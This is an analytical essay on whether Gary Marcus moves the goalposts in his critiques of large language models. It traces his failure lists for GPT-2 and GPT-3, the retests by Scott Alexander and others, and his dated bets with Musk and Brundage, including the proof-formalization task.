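# The charge that Gary Marcus moves the goalposts on AI, and his replies

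## What Marcus argues and what his critics charge

Gary Marcus (born 1970) is an American cognitive scientist and professor emeritus of psychology and neural science at New York University. He earned his doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology under the psychologist Steven Pinker, and later founded Geometric Intelligence, a machine-learning company that Uber bought in 2016. His Substack newsletter, *Marcus on AI*, has over 123,000 subscribers and began in May 2022, according to the blogger davegoldblatt's *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*. In it, Marcus mainly argues that large language models are unreliable and oversold, and that governments should regulate AI. In slides for the International Monetary Fund's evaluation office, he called for an AI agency in every country, an international agency, and an approval process before wide deployment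 like that of the US Food and Drug Administration. He was still calling for regulation in September 2026, in PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says*.

Critics say that Marcus moves the goalposts on AI's limits, meaning that after someone meets the test for one of his claims, he changes the test so that he never has to give up the claim. Marcus answers that his claim has not changed for decades and that recent systems succeed partly because their makers adopted methods he recommended.

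### The thesis

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and it is the core of today's chatbots and agents. Marcus's objection predates LLMs. He told Hoffmann in *‘Not on the Best Path’* that in 1998 he trained small neural networks on a trivial task, returning whatever number they were given (f(x) = x). He wrote the numbers in binary and used only even ones for training. The networks handled some even numbers not seen in training but failed systematically on odd ones. Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so no training example showed a final 1. A person who had grasped the rule "copy the input" would have copied odd numbers too. Marcus concluded that such networks interpolate well between examples and extrapolate badly beyond them, and he holds that LLMs have the same weakness on a much larger scale.

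Marcus says they lack two things. The first is reliable compositionality, the ability to work out the meaning of a whole from its parts and their arrangement, as in "a red cube on a blue cube". OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could paint an astronaut riding a horse, but Marcus reported in *The New Science of Alt Intelligence* in 2022 that it had trouble with the two cubes. In a tweet that April, preserved on the wiki page *Gary Marcus*, he wrote, "Compositionality *is* the wall". The second is a model of the world, a working record of what exists, where it is and what causes what. Hoffmann brought up river-crossing puzzles, for which LLMs gave answers that looked like the standard solution with absurd steps mixed in. Marcus argued that this happened because the models have no real representation of a man, a woman or a boat.

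Pure scaling means improving a model only by using more data, more computing power and more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). Marcus denies that this will supply either missing piece. He wants neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, such as program code, logic or a proof checker. A symbolic program can apply a rule to any number, even one unlike those it has handled before, which his 1998 networks could not do. Given x = y + 2 and y = 12, for example, it replaces y with 12 and returns 14.

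"The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, is a classic statement of the opposing view. Sutton argued that AI has advanced through more data and computation, not through hand-built knowledge. Marcus called him half right, because he thought Sutton's claim was nearly correct about the past but doubted it as a forecast.

The argument is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the breadth and flexibility of human intelligence. Marcus's standard for AGI is AI "at least as good, and resourceful, and wide-ranging, as human intelligence". Pinker, in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, thinks the whole notion of general intelligence is meaningless. With no agreed test for AGI, two people can watch the same system and disagree about whether it qualifies.

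### "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall"

The public dispute starts with Marcus's essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in the magazine Nautilus on 10 March 2022. In it he challenged the belief that deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, only needed to be scaled up. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had reported "scaling laws", regular improvements in language models as the models and their training data grew. Marcus objected that the laws tracked how well a model predicts words, which is not comprehension, and that they were observations that might stop holding, as Moore's law for computer chips arguably had.

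Much of the later quarrel is about the next passage, in which Marcus wrote that "we may already be running into scaling limits in deep learning" and that the field was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns". He cited research at DeepMind and elsewhere on models larger than GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. In that research, he wrote, "scaling starts to falter on some measures", and he listed toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He also cited a Google paper which found, in his summary, that bigger models became more fluent but no more trustworthy.

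So he expected the gains from size to stall on those measures, but he did not write that AI would stop improving. He hedged the passage with "may" and "perhaps" and gave no date or threshold. The title, however, has no hedge and covers all of deep learning.

In much of the essay, Marcus argued for hybrid systems that combine neural networks with symbolic methods. He emphasized the 2021 NetHack Challenge, a contest to play a dungeon game whose layout changes every time, in which a purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entries by a score of three to one. He counted AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as a hybrid success because it joined neural networks to an old symbolic method of searching through possible moves. He also wrote, "For the first time in 40 years, I finally feel some optimism about AI," though people remember the essay for its gloom.

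Four years later, in a post on X, Marcus (2026) complained that many people misremember the essay or never read it. He wrote that it was "neither about revenue or AI's potential upper limits". He said it argued that pure scaling of LLMs would not reach AGI and that the field would have to bring in symbolic tools, and he judged himself "100% correct" on this. The restatement fairly represents the essay's plea for hybrids but leaves out its passage on diminishing returns. That passage made a claim about how much models were gaining from extra size in 2022, and it was the part that results from the next few models could most quickly contradict.

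### The charge and the reply

Critics say Marcus keeps repeating the same argument. In their account, he publishes a list of things that a model gets wrong and concludes that the approach is missing something fundamental. A newer model then gets most of them right, and he publishes another list with the same conclusion. Scott Alexander described this cycle in June 2022 in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, and Todd (2025), in *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, traced it from GPT-2 through GPT-4 to o1. The last of these is a reasoning model, which is a language model trained further by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts) to work through a problem in steps before answering. One commenter on Todd's post imagined a future Marcus objecting that AI had solved only five of the six open Millennium Prize problems in mathematics and so needed a new approach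 for the last one.

The logical point behind the mockery is that anyone who counts a model's failures as evidence for Marcus's thesis must also count a bigger model's successes on the same questions as evidence against it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bigger model would fail a certain question 90% of the time if the thesis were true and 60% of the time if it were false. A failure then multiplies the odds in favor of the thesis by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, while a success multiplies them by 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. In this example, a success is stronger evidence than a failure. Marcus could reply that no single question tells us much either way, but that would weaken his lists of failures as evidence too.

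Marcus's reply is strongest in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, where he granted that a new model was probably more likely to answer any given question correctly. But he argued that the questions he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had published were samples from broad classes of problem, including physical reasoning, social reasoning and keeping track of objects. A model could answer those questions correctly and still be weak at the same kinds of problem. Companies keep their training data secret, so the published questions might also have been used to train the next model. On this view, the test is whether people can still easily find failures of the same kinds in the new model, and in 2022 Marcus was sure that he and Davis could.

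Marcus wrote that the "overall goalposts have remained the same" and traced them to *Rebooting AI*, his 2019 book with Davis, which went to press before either had heard of GPT-2. He also wrote that LLMs on their own are inherently weak at understanding the physical and psychological world, and added, "If that ever changes, I can retire." This makes his thesis refutable in principle, but he did not specify there how few or how obscure the failures would have to be to count as that change.

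Pinker, who was Marcus's doctoral adviser and so is not a neutral party, also defended him. He argued that Marcus and Davis were testing a scientific hypothesis, that human language works the way GPT-3 does. Scientists don't commit to one permanent benchmark for an empirical question, he said, because they develop better tests as they learn more. This is right about the question of how the mind works. The defense is weaker on the engineering question of whether bigger models will lead to humanlike AI, which Pinker himself treats as separate. Investors and governments use engineering forecasts to judge what to expect, so they need to know what would count as a forecast's failure.

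### Four practices under one name

The word "goalposts" runs together four different things. An invented reviewer of translation software can illustrate all of them.

Dropping a stated test once it is met is moving the goalposts in the strict sense. In 2020 the reviewer writes that a program will know German when it passes the court interpreters' examination. The program passes in 2022, and she writes that examinations prove nothing. She is at fault unless she can show that the test was defective, for example because the answers had leaked. Even then, she should tell her readers that she once trusted it.

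*Replacing old examples with new ones while keeping the thesis.* The reviewer claims that the program loses track of whom a pronoun refers to, and prints ten sentences that it gets wrong. The next version gets all ten right. She prints ten new sentences of the same kind, and it fails on six. She has done nothing wrong, since her claim was about pronouns and not about the first ten sentences. She would be at fault if the new sentences were harder and she didn't mention it, or if she had to try a thousand to find the six failures. If a thesis is supported only by increasingly rare failures, it has become narrower, whether or not its author says so. Most of the lists that Alexander and Todd complain about are of this kind, so pointing out that the lists changed can't settle the charge.

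*Narrowing the thesis.* In 2020 she writes that no neural program will translate a contract reliably. By 2024 some do, and she now writes that none will do so without a dictionary to consult. The narrower claim may well be true, and researchers often narrow their claims, but she would be at fault if she told readers she had said this all along. For Marcus, the question is whether "deep learning is hitting a wall" and "pure scaling will not reach AGI" are the same claim. The difference matters for reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning. On a strict reading, reinforcement learning is more than pure scaling, so these models' successes don't refute the narrower claim. But it also adds no explicit rules to the network, so any success a reasoning model has without outside tools counts against the idea that symbols were the missing ingredient.

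*Reclassifying a success as support.* The reviewer said in 2020 that neural translators would need a dictionary. When a version with a dictionary does well, she counts the result as support for her view. That is fair if she asked for a dictionary beforehand and the translations get much worse without it. It is a fault if she now counts the spell-checker as a dictionary without acknowledging the change.

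Marcus makes a claim of this last kind about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he says it is neurosymbolic because conventional rule-based code surrounds and directs the language model, and he calls it "massive vindication". He did call for hybrids early and often, so his claim to priority is sound. The difficulty is that the term is so broad. In the Nautilus essay he described symbol manipulation as the staple of virtually all software engineering, and every chatbot runs inside ordinary software. If running inside ordinary software were enough, GPT-3 would have been neurosymbolic too. A stricter case is Lean, a program that checks whether a mathematical proof written in its formal language is correct. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) credits Lean with a large part in that proof.

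To tell these practices apart, a reader needs Marcus's earlier claim in its original wording, because both he and his critics paraphrase from memory. The reader also needs the date, to know which systems existed when he wrote. Todd's sharpest complaint was that in February 2025 Marcus drew conclusions from the free version of ChatGPT when a stronger model was available for $20 a month. Finally, the reader needs Marcus's later judgement of the claim, because an AI critic who stops mentioning a test may have conceded it or forgotten it.

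All three are available for at least one of his tests. In 2014 Marcus proposed a "comprehension challenge", in which an AI system would watch a film and answer questions about why the characters acted as they did or why a line was funny. About a decade later he told Hoffmann that he thought the challenge was still beyond current AI, and that he would be "genuinely impressed" by a system that could do it reliably with new films outside its training data.

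## Failures that later models fixed

In January 2020 Marcus published a list of simple questions that GPT-2 got wrong. OpenAI had trained this language model on 40 gigabytes of web text. In *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, Marcus (2020) used it to test an old idea in philosophy, that a mind can learn almost everything from experience, with little built in. He praised the model's fluency, then asked it to finish short passages. When a passage put two trophies on a table and then added another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. It counted 24 cookies on four plates that held one each. It completed "I grew up in Athens. I speak fluent" with "Greek", but when he tried five smaller places, it got only one right, the Spanish city of Figueres.

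Marcus concluded that the blank-slate approach had had every advantage and that "so far it has failed", so it was time "to consider investing in different approaches". A month later, Marcus (2020) went further in *The Next Decade in AI*. He argued that AI systems must reason with detailed internal models of the world, and that systems without them "will forever resemble GPT-2", getting some things right but never becoming dependable.

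Marcus and Ernest Davis wrote the next list for GPT-3, which had over a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2. OpenAI did not give them access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the questions for them. *GPT-3, Bloviator* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) listed six failures in MIT Technology Review that August. In GPT-3's continuations, someone died after drinking cranberry juice with a teaspoon of grape juice in it, a lawyer went to court in a bathing suit, and a host sawed off the top half of a door to get a table through the doorway. Marcus and Davis wrote that more data makes for more fluent language but "does not make for trustworthy intelligence".

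The six came from a much longer record, which the article linked to. In *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, Marcus and Davis (2020) listed 157 runs and graded 71 as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed. They called these totals "essentially meaningless" because they had picked questions they expected to be hard and dropped any that AI Dungeon, a game that used a version of GPT-3, had handled well. Summers-Stay ran most prompts twice, once with GPT-3 always giving its most likely continuation and once with some randomness. For two of the six printed failures, GPT-3 gave an acceptable answer on the other run, including one in which the host took the table apart. A single answer, right or wrong, was therefore weak evidence of what GPT-3 could do.

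### One question through four models

In one of Marcus's questions, which turns up in nearly every round, the speaker left some clothes at the dry cleaner's yesterday, has not picked them up, and asks where they are. Another question asks how many frogs are on a log if there were six, then two left and three joined. The correct answer is seven. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, tried both questions again on an updated GPT-3. The GPT-4 answer to the dry cleaner question comes from a LessWrong forum post, *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*, whose writer did not try the frog question.

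| Model | Where are my clothes? | How many frogs? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (February 2020) | "at my mom's house" | "seventeen" |
| GPT-3 (August 2020) | "I have a lot of clothes" | "seven" |
| Updated GPT-3 (June 2022) | "Your clothes are at the dry cleaners" | "5" |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Correct | Not tried |

Marcus had written in 2020 that answering the laundry question takes an internal model of the world and a way of updating it, and that GPT-2 "simply doesn't have that". OpenAI had not added an explicit world model to GPT-3 by 2022, so either the network had learned something equivalent or a program can answer the question without one. The first possibility counts against Marcus's thesis. The second is compatible with his thesis, but it means he was wrong about what the question requires, and it leaves open how many other questions a program can answer without a world model.

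GPT-3 answered the question about frogs correctly in 2020 but incorrectly two years later, so the results on the laundry question don't show that models always improve.

### The exchange with Scott Alexander

People were rerunning Marcus's questions well before the best-known retest. In *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?*, a LessWrong user told GPT-3 that it was playing the physicist Stephen Hawking, and it then handled all the GPT-2 questions the user tried. Marcus and Davis's answer to such retests was that some wording will often get the right answer out of GPT-3, but nobody knows beforehand which wording.

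In June 2022 Alexander tested the updated GPT-3 on nine of the GPT-2 prompts and all six of the printed GPT-3 prompts, using Marcus's exact words. He reported the results in "My Bet: AI Size Solves Flubs" on Astral Codex Ten. By his count, it got between five and seven of the nine GPT-2 prompts right, depending on how strictly they were graded, and 4.5 of the six GPT-3 prompts. The half point was for the prompt about the lawyer, who still wore the bathing suit but now had an excuse for the judge. Alexander also tried a similar question alongside each original, in case OpenAI had added Marcus's examples to the training data by hand.

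He thought the questions caused some of the remaining errors. GPT-3 still had a person from Trenton, New Jersey, speak fluent Spanish, but he pointed out that Americans don't usually tell each other they are fluent in English. He concluded that Marcus might be right that GPT models lacked some essential part of intelligence, but that if later versions kept fixing Marcus's examples within a year or two, the examples could not be evidence of what was missing.

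The title claimed more than the test could show. OpenAI had built the 2020 model to continue a text, and "I have a lot of clothes" is a possible next line in a story. By 2022 the company had changed more than the model's size. It had also trained GPT-3 to follow instructions, which makes it more likely to treat a question as something to answer.

Marcus replied the next day in "What does it mean when an AI fails?". He saw "zero qualitative change" in the newer systems, which in his view still had no cognitive models of the world. He offered to bet that he and Davis could find many failures in GPT-4 within a day of getting unrestricted access, though it might take "three paragraphs in a prompt rather than one to break it". He also shared a new example from Davis, who had told GPT-3 that Sally's cow died yesterday and asked when it would be alive again. GPT-3's step-by-step answer was nine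 months, the time it takes for a new cow to be born.

Davis rightly objected that Alexander had tested only questions GPT-3 used to get wrong, so he could find improvement but not deterioration. Because the model's answers are partly random, some old failures would also become successes by chance. Davis and Marcus therefore reran 80 of their prompts, including those GPT-3 had answered well, and counted 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed responses. The success rate was 50%, up from 45% in 2020.

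This figure is a useful correction to Alexander's, but it also has problems. In 2020 the same two men had "firmly" discouraged researchers from using the collection to evaluate progress. They were also parties to the dispute, and they graded strictly. For a story about a diner who has soup but no spoon, GPT-3 suggested asking the waiter for a spoon or, if there were none, for a fork or a straw. They marked this as a failure because of the fork. They acknowledged that the bizarre answers had become much rarer, but a count of flawless responses largely leaves out that improvement.

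In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander turned down the GPT-4 bet because he agreed that Marcus would find plenty of failures, but he disagreed about what they meant. GPT-2 had about a billion parameters and GPT-3 about a hundred billion, while a human brain might have the equivalent of a hundred trillion, a figure he called "irresponsible". GPT-2, 100,000 times smaller than the brain, reasoned badly, and GPT-3, 1,000 times smaller, reasoned noticeably better. He could not see how anyone could conclude from this that bigger models would never reason well.

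Alexander then put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73% to GPT-3's 63%. The gap means little with only one child, but his argument did not depend on its size. He argued that a five-year-old who makes silly mistakes has all the parts of the brain that an adult has and does the same things less well, so silly mistakes alone cannot prove that a system lacks a special faculty for modelling the world. He suspected, with close to 50-50 confidence, that enough pattern-matching turns into a world model.

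In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus first objected to the word "prove", quoting Alexander as writing that Marcus thinks GPT's failures "prove" that purely statistical AI is a dead end. Marcus said he would never claim to have proven anything, and that the failures were "evidence (not proof)" for taking other approaches seriously. Alexander's post now has "provide evidence" in that sentence, so he seems to have changed it. Marcus was right about his GPT-2 essay, which hedged with "so far" and "consider", although "will forever resemble GPT-2" sounds certain. The correction also doesn't answer Alexander's main question of how much anyone can learn about a large model from the failures of a small one.

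Marcus responded to the comparison with the child by saying that people are bad at arithmetic too, and that nobody would call a machine an AGI because it made arithmetic errors. This is a fair point about the standard for AGI, but it doesn't answer Alexander's point, which was about what we can infer from an error about the process that produced it.

Alexander had given a 40% chance that the first AGI would need no further paradigm shift, and a 66% chance that it would not need one built around the neurosymbolic systems Marcus favors. Marcus accepted both bets, putting the chance that the field needs a paradigm shift at 90% and the chance that it will have to include symbol manipulation at 80%. Neither bet can be settled until people agree that AGI has arrived.

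### GPT-4 and the problem of published questions

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* tested the model on every prompt from Alexander's post, after an instruction to keep its answers short, and judged all the answers correct. The prompts appear to be Alexander's nine GPT-2 prompts plus his six GPT-3 prompts, though people often describe them as 15 problems that Marcus set for GPT-3. They are therefore a small selection of what Marcus and Davis had tried, and every one was a past failure. Davis's objection to the 2022 retest also applies here.

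By then the questions had been on the web for up to three years. In March 2022 a writer on a statistics blog had already asked, in *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022), whether OpenAI was fixing embarrassing answers behind the scenes. GPT-3 had once given rambling replies about corn and krill to a question about a strange correlation with Donald Trump's tweets, but now gave the same sensible sentence every time. Under the GPT-4 post, one commenter strongly suspected that OpenAI had trained the model on Marcus's questions. Another replied that the blog posts on the web contained GPT-3's wrong answers, not the right ones, so reading them should not have helped much. A third had reworded a couple of the questions and found that GPT-4 did just as well. That is a small sample, but rewording the questions is the right way to test for memorization, and the result is evidence against it.

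Marcus called GPT-4 "one more giant step for hype" and complained that without knowing what it was trained on, nobody could explain its successes or predict its failures. The secrecy makes it harder for both Marcus and his critics to prove their case, because neither side can show whether the training data included the test questions.

Marcus also reported a new failure in a tweet that a commenter quoted. He granted "zero doubt" that GPT-4 was better than GPT-3 but said it could not understand the word "third". Other commenters discussed whether such errors come from the way GPT models process text, in chunks that are often several letters long. Picking out the third word of a sentence is not in any of the six classes of problem that Marcus and Davis had named in 2020, so failing at it is little evidence of whether those classes were still hard.

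### The image bet

Alexander's other bet was with a commenter called Vitor. Marcus had no part in it. Alexander had written that he expected DALL-E 2's trouble with complicated prompts "to go away with a few months of future research". Vitor thought that a real solution would be about as hard as human-level AI itself, and reminded him that one of his earlier forecasts about the growth of GPT models had been far too fast. In June 2022 they bet $100 on five prompts:

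- stained glass showing a woman in a library, where the raven on her shoulder has a key in its mouth
- an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
- digital art of a child riding through a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail
- a 3D render of an astronaut in space holding a fox that is wearing lipstick
- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

On 1 June 2025 the best available model would make ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the five, one image or more was right in every detail. Because some models refused to draw people, robots could stand in for them. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, would settle any disagreement. Alexander, in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, gave the history of the attempts:

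| Date | Model | Prompts passed |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Best then available | 0 |
| September 2022 | Google Imagen | 3 according to Alexander, 1 according to Surge |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 according to Surge |
| December 2024 | Google Imagen 3 | 3 according to Alexander |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | 5 according to Alexander; Gwern agreed that he had won |

In September 2022 Alexander announced that he had won a three-year bet after three months. His readers protested, and Edwin Chen of the data-labelling company Surge had his professional evaluators check the images. They accepted the cat but rejected the llama, which had no clear bell on its tail, and the farmer, who did not look like a farmer and whose basketball was closer to orange than red. Alexander withdrew the claim. In January 2024 Chen's team passed the cat and the farmer but still found no bell on the llama and no key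 in the raven's mouth. In 2025 ChatGPT 4o got the images right on the first try, although Gwern called the ball red only after allowing for a yellow tint.

Alexander won the bet, but his "few months" was wrong by about two years, even on his own generous count. His premature claim also shows how easily someone with a stake sees what he hopes to see. That is a reason to have outside judges for Marcus's lists as well.

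In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus agreed that Alexander had won the bet. He objected to the opening line of Alexander's post, which described the bet as being about whether AI would "master image compositionality". Passing three prompts out of five is a much smaller achievement. Marcus said he had stayed out of the bet in 2022 because he thought it was stupid, since a company can always train a model on well-known problems. He then asked GPT-4o to draw five characters in a row on a stage: a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear, a child carrying a donkey, and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. It failed on all four attempts. On the first, the person had two arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had one wheel.

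Marcus took this as a sign that GPT-4o did well on prompts people had already discussed and worse on new ones. But his new prompt was also much harder than the old ones. It had more figures, most of which rarely appear in photographs or paintings. To separate the effect of novelty from that of difficulty, he needed a new prompt about as hard as the old ones, and he had already tried one. GPT-4o correctly drew a nightclub scene in which a scientist held up a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top of it. That is only one image, but it is evidence against the idea that the model had only learned the five famous prompts.

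Alexander had found a limit too. GPT-4o could not quite draw a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper with a specified headline, and a raven holding a key. He compared this to a person trying to hold too many instructions in mind at once, but admitted that he could not prove it. He also noted that the comparison is weak in one respect, because the model has the prompt in front of it the whole time.

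Marcus had found half a dozen clear failures in less than an hour, and he ended by predicting that such counterexamples "will still be easy to find at the end of 2027".

### Testing the free model

In the GPT-2, GPT-3 and image disputes, Marcus tested models that were new at the time, or as close to them as he could get. In February 2025, Todd complained that Marcus had stopped doing so. Marcus had asked the free version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-4o, for a table of every US state with its population, area and median household income, and the model left out several states. He had also asked it to count the vowels in the names of Canadian provinces. He concluded from errors like these that belief in imminent AGI was a "madness of crowds".

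Todd gave the first request to o1, a reasoning model, which listed all 50 states. It also added a column for population density, and it seemed to count vowels correctly when he asked about the states instead of the provinces. He acknowledged that the data probably still contained some mistakes, and he agreed with Marcus that AI agents did not yet work well.

Marcus's test was a reasonable test of what most of the public was getting, since most people do not pay. But it was poor evidence of how close the field was to AGI, which depends on what the best systems can do. Todd said afterwards that he had been unsure whether publishing the post was a good idea, and that he and Marcus had "smoothed things over a bit" on Twitter.

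### What would count as a refutation

The fixed examples seriously weaken one of Marcus's claims. In 2020 he and Davis wrote that a hundred times more data had helped "only a bit" and that GPT's fundamental flaws remained. Within three years, a model of the same general family was answering all six of their printed examples correctly. The examples were a very poor guide to what language models would be unable to do.

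These fixes are weaker evidence against the claim that language models lack a general ability to reason about the world. Pinker held that even if every new GPT avoided the blunders of the last one, this would not show that the series was approaching AGI. He is right that no finite list of questions can show it. But he also argued that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write legal briefs because it could not represent intentions. People now use its successors for both. If defenders of the claim accept neither correct answers nor useful work as evidence against it, they need to say what evidence they would accept.

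In 2022, Marcus promised to post a video admitting he was wrong if a "GPT-10", just like GPT-3 but bigger, could take in whole novels and films and answer subtle questions about the characters. This is a clear test of pure scaling, and to his credit he named it in advance. It may never be run, because companies have stopped building models that are just GPT-3 but bigger, and a reasoning model that passed would not meet his condition.

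His forecast for the end of 2027 is better, because it has a date and covers whatever models exist by then. It still needs a definition of "easy". His 2025 search suggests six clear failures in an hour's work, from prompts no more complicated than his five characters on a stage. Someone other than Marcus or Alexander should grade the images. One commenter on the GPT-4 post proposed a similar check for text, arguing that if a class of problems stays hard, somebody should be able to build a benchmark from it that new models keep failing.

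Alexander needs a test as much as Marcus does, because "wait a year or two" can excuse any failure indefinitely. He offered one in 2022, when he gave a 66% chance that before 2030 a language model based on deep learning would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning. As a standard, he suggested that the model might beat a ten-year-old on questions like Marcus's.

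## Dated predictions and what counts as being right

At the end of May 2022, Elon Musk tweeted that he expected AGI by 2029. Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, offered to bet him $100,000 that he was wrong, and listed five things that AI would still be unable to do in 2029:

- watch a film and say accurately who the characters are and what drives them
- read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text
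- work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description or by talking to a non-expert, without gluing together existing libraries
- convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

He had adapted the list from one he wrote with Davis, and he ordered the tasks from those easiest for most people to those needing the most expertise. Musk would win if AI managed at least three of the five. Others soon brought the pool to $500,000 (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022, *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*). Musk did not answer, so the offer remained a dated public forecast and never became a bet.

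In June 2024 Marcus added that a single system would have to do all three tasks. He dated the addition and marked it as a later clarification, and it fits his original remark that one or two successes would not make a system general. But it makes the test harder for AI than the version he published in 2022. The change may not matter much, because one chatbot can now read, watch video, write code and work on proofs.

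How the five predictions stand in late 2026 depends a good deal on what "reliably" and "arbitrary" mean. The cooking prediction is the safest for Marcus, because it needs a robot that can cope with a kitchen it has never seen. Even the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who believes that the Singularity (a runaway growth in AI's abilities) has already started, admitted in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026) that he still unloads his own dishwasher.

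In 2022, GPT-3 could take in only a few pages at a time. Current models can take in a whole novel and discuss the characters' motives, so AI can probably do the novel task as ordinarily understood. Films are harder to judge because a model must also follow faces, gestures and silences. Marcus set no error rate for either task, but he defined AGI in the letter as having "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". A fair test would therefore compare a model's mistakes with those of an attentive human reader or viewer.

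The coding task has the opposite problem, because its standard is too high for people. Ten thousand lines of new code nearly always contain a bug, whoever writes them, so AI could fail a literal "bug-free" test that good programmers would fail too. If "bug-free" means about as few bugs as a professional would leave, coding agents have a serious chance of passing. In his April 2026 essay on Claude Code, Marcus called the agent "impressive and possibly game-changing" but said it "ain't perfect, or even close".

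AI has gone furthest on the proof task, for reasons given below. That makes two probable successes, two arguable ones and one that looks distant, with three years left. If Musk had accepted the bet, Marcus would now be more likely to lose than win. But Marcus also "absolutely" guaranteed in the letter that Tesla would not ship cars in 2022 or 2023 that could drive themselves anywhere, and it didn't.

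### The bet with Miles Brundage

Musk made a bolder prediction in 2024, that AI would be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet him $1 million that it would not, and a supporter, Damion Hankejh, raised the offer to $10 million. Musk did not reply this time either. Marcus needed only one intellectual task at which the best humans still beat AI, so he would have won easily, and winning would have told us little about his judgement.

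The lists he published with the offer are more useful. He named eleven things ordinary people do that he seriously doubted AI would do by the end of 2025, including babysitting, learning a new video game within hours, and writing legal briefs without invented cases. He added three that only the most talented people can do. He allowed that AI might do some of these in time, but not all.

These lists, together with the earlier one for Musk, supplied the tasks for a bet that someone did accept. Miles Brundage is an AI policy researcher who had left OpenAI two months before. On 30 December 2024, Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed on ten tasks, none of which needs a body. AI would have to:

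- follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes
- answer questions about a new novel
- write short biographies and obituaries of New York Times quality without obvious hallucinations
- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases
- write the 10,000 lines of bug-free code
- convert proofs into checkable form
- write Pulitzer-caliber books
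- write Oscar-caliber screenplays
- make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries

AI must produce the books, screenplays and discoveries with little or no human help. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027. There are only seven tasks besides these three, so he needs at least one prize-level achievement.

Brundage also gave long odds, putting up $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000. That makes sense as a wager only if he thought he had a better than 91% chance of winning, or about that. Marcus needed to believe only that his own chance was above about 9%. The two men later added a note that the odds reflect Brundage's confidence, not Marcus's. Both will donate their stakes whoever wins.

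Some of the terms favor AI. The judges, whom the two men will choose together, may count a task that nobody has attempted if it looks feasible with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. They may also accept some tailoring of a system to each task, a looser standard than the single system Marcus wanted for the Musk offer.

The bet has 13 months to run. As of June 2026, its page recorded no result or concession. According to Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. The prize-level tasks are the most likely to keep him from losing, although mathematical results from 2026 have given Brundage an argument about discoveries.

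### How the proof task got easier

Both lists require AI to convert "arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature" into formal proofs. If "arbitrary" is taken literally, nobody could do this. Some published proofs are wrong, and a mathematician would have to repair them before they could pass a checker. Many others rely on results that nobody has formalized, so converting a ten-page paper might first require formalizing hundreds of pages of other people's work.

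The mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about how the challenge worked and discussed them with Davis, who had originally framed it. Marcus and Brundage then added a footnote that softened the challenge. The papers may cite only theorems and definitions that existing formal libraries contain, or that a reader can trace back to those libraries within a limited number of extra pages. Marcus and Brundage left that limit to be announced. AI succeeds if it converts all 20 of 20 such papers from different areas of mathematics, and the judges make the final decision.

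In this case Marcus publicly agreed to make a test easier three years before the deadline, whereas his critics accuse him of making tests harder after machines pass them.

The pass mark is still strict. On the prediction site Manifold, *In 2029, will any AI be able to take an arbitrary proof* interprets the same words as requiring at least 75% of the proofs in mathematics preprints on arXiv in 2029. Suppose a system had a 75% chance of converting each of the 20 papers, independently. Its chance of converting all of them would be 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. At 90% per paper it would be about 12%, and the system would need almost 97% per paper for an even chance. Readers could therefore disagree sharply about whether the same system had done the task.

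Recent work has made that disagreement less important. In October 2026 the company Axiom released a complete Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof takes up roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce about 43.1 million lines of Lean. They had to resolve 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record, besides many small errors. Nine days after the proof's release, Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* announced the release of a formal version of the Stacks Project, a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry.

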